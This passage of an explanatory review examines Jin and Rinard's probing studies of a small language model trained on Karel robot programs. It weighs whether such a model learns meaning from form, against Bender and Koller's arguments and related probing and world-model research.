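Jin and Rinard train probes to predict the robot's offset from its starting space. But the next instruction depends mainly on how far the robot still has to go, so a model might represent that distance instead. A probe would then have to combine it with the starting and finishing positions to get the offset, which could be one reason larger probes do better. Editing the offset might also have little effect, even if the model tracked the robot closely. It would be worth training probes on the remaining distance and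 the remaining turn too, and testing edits to both.

### Why the other models do not settle the question

The taxi model learned a single city, so it could store one street map and use it for every ride, whereas the Karel model gets new obstacles in every text and has to read them from the prompt. The Karel model also has to track which way the robot faces, because the effect of every `move` depends on it. The taxi model doesn't need to track this because the taxi's moves are compass directions. Finally, the Karel model has to find one sequence of instructions that works for five different starting states, which neither the cube models nor the Sudoku model had to do.

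What a model learns depends heavily on its training routes, even within the same city. Beckmann and colleagues also examined a model of the same size as the large random-walk model, trained on slightly varied shortest routes. Although it had seen more text in total, its position was readable at only 17.1% of intersections, against 99.6% for the random-walk model. Edits to its position worked at 16.9%, against 94.0%. Karel's random programs are more like random walks than shortest routes, so it is plausible that the Karel model tracks the robot and uses the result. But if a change of routes can make this much difference within one city, the taxi results cannot replace an edit to the Karel model itself.

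## What does the result say about learning meaning from text, and how far does it reach?

Jin and Rinard's claims became narrower as the work developed. In the 2023 study, they rejected two broad hypotheses about language models and concluded that their results support the position that "meaning is learnable from form", where form is the text itself, without anything the text is about. A workshop version, *Meaning in Language Models* (2023), describes the work more modestly, as a framework for studying how meaning emerges. In the 2024 study, they rejected only the narrower hypothesis about formal semantics and concluded that training on next-token prediction does not prevent a model of code from learning semantics.

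The headline of the MIT News article, "LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve", makes a much broader claim about language models in general and about reality, whereas the result concerns one small model and a simulated grid. In the article, Rinard refers more carefully to an internal model of "the simulated reality".

### Are the grids part of the text or part of the meaning?

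Jin and Rinard set out to test a view that comes largely from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the English messages passing through it. The octopus can keep up small talk, but it can't help when someone asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, because it has never connected the words to the things they refer to. Researchers disagree about this. In a 2022 survey that Jin and Rinard cite, 51% of respondents in the field thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

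For programming languages, Bender and Koller use a simpler definition, in which the meaning of a program is the function that maps its inputs to its outputs. They imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, with no sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program. By contrast, the Karel training texts include many sample inputs and outputs, with 2.5 million worked examples in the 2024 training set.

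The most serious objection to the claim that the model learned meaning from form is that it could not have learned what the instructions do without the grids. The generator picks instructions at random, so the programs alone are random strings of five symbols. If `move` and `turnLeft` exchanged meanings, the strings would look the same, and no learner could tell from them which symbol moves the robot.

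Code that people write is more informative. For example, programmers rarely write a left turn followed by a right turn, which is a clue that the two cancel out. Text can also contain clues about which actions are possible. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained Transformers on sequences of actions labeled as possible or impossible, without any descriptions of states. They could extract rules for the actions from the trained networks that were good enough for ordinary planning software to use. Ordinary text lacks such labels. The reduced version of Karel also lacks clues about when an action is possible, because every instruction is always possible.

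The model had to go beyond its examples in one respect, because the grids show only what whole programs of at least six instructions do, and the probes test for the states in between. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a model trained only to predict the next token can learn something about the effects of single steps from examples of what whole programs do. This is narrower than the claim that "meaning is learnable from form".

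### Does a learner need help to interpret examples?

Bender and Koller anticipated part of this argument. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which check that code gives the expected output for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get the meaning of Java from such tests, but only if it is "equipped by its human developer with the ability to identify and interpret unit tests". They say that this learner has partial grounding (some connection between the text and what it is about) as well as form.

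Jin and Rinard reply that their model had no such equipment, because nobody told it that the grids come in pairs or that the program turns one into the other. This is a good answer to Bender and Koller's condition, but it does not refute their main argument, because they already count input-output examples as more than form.

The layout of the training text may also have given the model some of the help that Bender and Koller had in mind. Every text has ten grids of the same size in the same order, followed by a program that is always correct, whereas tests on GitHub are mixed in with a lot of other code.

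Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) found in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* that the way examples are presented can make a large difference. They trained models on statements that two logical expressions have the same value, such as (T∧F)=(F∨F), where T is true and F is false. They then tested whether a probe could tell from the models' activations if two new expressions were equal.

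| Training statements | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| *a*=*b* only | 50.5% |
| *a*=*b*, with *b*=*a* | 50.3% |
| *a*=*b*, with *a*=*a* and *b*=*b* | 92.7% |
| All of these | 98.8% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the first model had learned nothing that the probe could detect. It apparently needed examples like *a*=*a* to learn what the equals sign means. Bender and Koller were right that a learner may need help to interpret examples, but here the help came from more text rather than a built-in ability.

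### Why an impossibility proof does not apply

Some meanings provably cannot be learned from examples. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) consider a learner that can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner can make any finite number of these checks.

Their first theorem shows that the learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it can appear, a property they call strong transparency. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the first string with the same value. Two expressions then have the same representation exactly when they have the same value.

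Their second theorem is a negative result about a family of languages, each with a hidden number *M* that may be any whole number or infinity. Each program tests whether some number *n* is less than *M*. Suppose the learner has asked about values of *n* up to 1,000 and the answer was always "true". *M* could still be 1,001 or infinite. More questions only move the problem to larger numbers, so the learner can never be sure of the answer for every program.

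In their 2023 study, Jin and Rinard contrasted their result with this work, which they said argued that language models cannot learn what programs mean from textual hints. That description overlooks the first theorem. In their 2024 study, they instead say, correctly, that the proof depends on strong assumptions that Karel does not satisfy.

One such assumption is that the hidden number has no upper limit. Karel has no such unlimited number, since its grids have 64 spaces and each space can hold at most ten markers. Merrill and colleagues point out that with a limit on *n*, the learner can find *M* by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten questions for numbers up to 1,000. The proof also requires the learner to be right in every context. A model that solves 92.4% of its test specifications would fail that standard even if it had learned a great deal. The theorem and the Karel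 results are therefore compatible.

### Does it help that instructions always mean the same thing?

Karel should be a fairly easy case because its instructions follow the same rules in every program. But the result of a `move` depends on context, since it takes the robot north after some instructions and east after others. The rules fit Merrill and colleagues' idea of transparency, but the states that the probes test for do not.

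Wu and colleagues measured how much context affects a model's ability to learn meaning. They changed their logical language so that the surrounding symbols could reverse the value of a T or an F, and left everything else the same. For a model similar to GPT-2, probe accuracy fell from 98.8% to 79.9%. When the model evaluated expressions directly, average accuracy fell less, from 97.0% to 91.1%, though the 91.1% average varied a lot with the wording of the prompt. Context-dependent meanings were harder to learn, or at least harder for a probe to find, but far from impossible.

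Wu and colleagues also tested whether language models represent a kind of context dependence in English that Karel lacks. If two names refer to the same person, swapping them usually preserves the truth of a sentence, but it may not in a sentence about what someone believes. They found little sign that the largest GPT-2 and BERT models represented this difference. Those models date from 2018 and 2019, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

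### Does the model have a "world model"?

Arguments about whether a network "understands" something often stall because people use the word differently. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes testable criteria for whether a network has learned a world model. The basic criterion is that a simple function can recover a simplified state of the world from the network's activations, and further criteria rule out trivial cases.

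| Criterion | What it requires | Does the Karel model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | A small probe can read the state from the activations | Partly |
| Learned | A similar probe cannot read the state from the raw input | Probably, at least in part |
| Emergent | A similar probe cannot read the state from the output | Very probably |
| Causal | The represented state determines some aspect of the output | Unknown |

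Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow linear probes and small networks for the first criterion, and they accept approximate matches. The Karel scores of 63.2% to 82.3% therefore meet this criterion, but an approximate match suggests a world model that explains only part of what the network does.

Nobody has tested the second criterion directly by training the same probes on the grids and instructions. The causal follow-up's test with rotated meanings provides indirect evidence. The original and rotated states should, on average, be equally easy to work out from the raw text, but the probes recover the original states more accurately from the model's activations. At least part of the information they recover must therefore come from the model's training.

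At each point in a program, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. These few probabilities can hardly specify the positions of five robots, although a low probability for `move` might indicate an obstacle. The Karel model therefore very probably meets the third criterion. Testing the fourth requires editing the activations. Even a successful edit would show only partial control, because the next instruction also depends on the robot's destination and the markers, which the abstract state leaves out.

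Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also allow a world model to be local, meaning that it works only in some situations. This fits the Karel model, which was trained only on 8 by 8 grids. But their definition covers only states and leaves the effects of actions to future work, and Karel's semantics consist entirely of those effects. A model could meet all their criteria by tracking the robot in familiar programs without having learned the rules in a general form.

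### Beyond five instructions

Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist and linguist at Brown University who was not involved in the research, told MIT News that the experimental design is "elegant". She said the semantics of code, unlike those of natural language, can be directly observed and manipulated. She called the findings optimistic, suggesting that "maybe" language models can learn something deeper about what language means.

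The control Pavlick praises comes from keeping the language very small. In the same article, Jin acknowledged that the language was very simple and the model relatively small, and said later work would use a more general setting. The causal follow-up, published the month before the article, uses the same five instructions.

Fuller versions of Karel, such as the one in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), have loops, conditionals and tests such as `frontIsClear`, which checks the space ahead. These features would complicate the probing experiments. If a program repeats `move` until something blocks the robot's path, the robot might take two steps on one grid and six on another. The word `move` would then no longer correspond to a single state on each grid, and researchers would have to decide which state the probe should predict. With conditionals,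 the five robots could also follow different instructions, so the model could no longer count turns once for all of them.

Because the programs are random, the experiments also can't test whether a model can learn what a speaker intends, which is what Bender and Koller mean by meaning in natural language.

Each study also appears to describe a single training run, and both use the same architecture. Wu and colleagues gave the same kind of training text to a masked language model, which learns to fill in blanks instead of predicting the next token. Their simple probe scored 50.1% on it, no better than guessing, even though the model was right 95.4% of the time when it evaluated expressions directly. Repeating the Karel experiments on another architecture could therefore produce much lower probe scores even if the model had learned just as much.

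No other group seems to have published a replication or extended the experiments to programs with loops. The closest recent work studies large models that write ordinary code. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) uses probes to predict properties of Python programs from the activations of models working on them. The best probe for whether a program was well formed scored 0.78, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Such properties describe the whole program, not the states it passes through as it runs.

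*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) goes further by changing the activations. When a model was about to write a program, the researchers transferred its representation of that program from one programming language to another. In one case, the model then wrote Java that handled repetition in the style of Haskell, a very different language. Unlike the Karel studies, this gives evidence that the representation affects the output. However, the evidence concerns the general approach to a program, not the state after each instruction.
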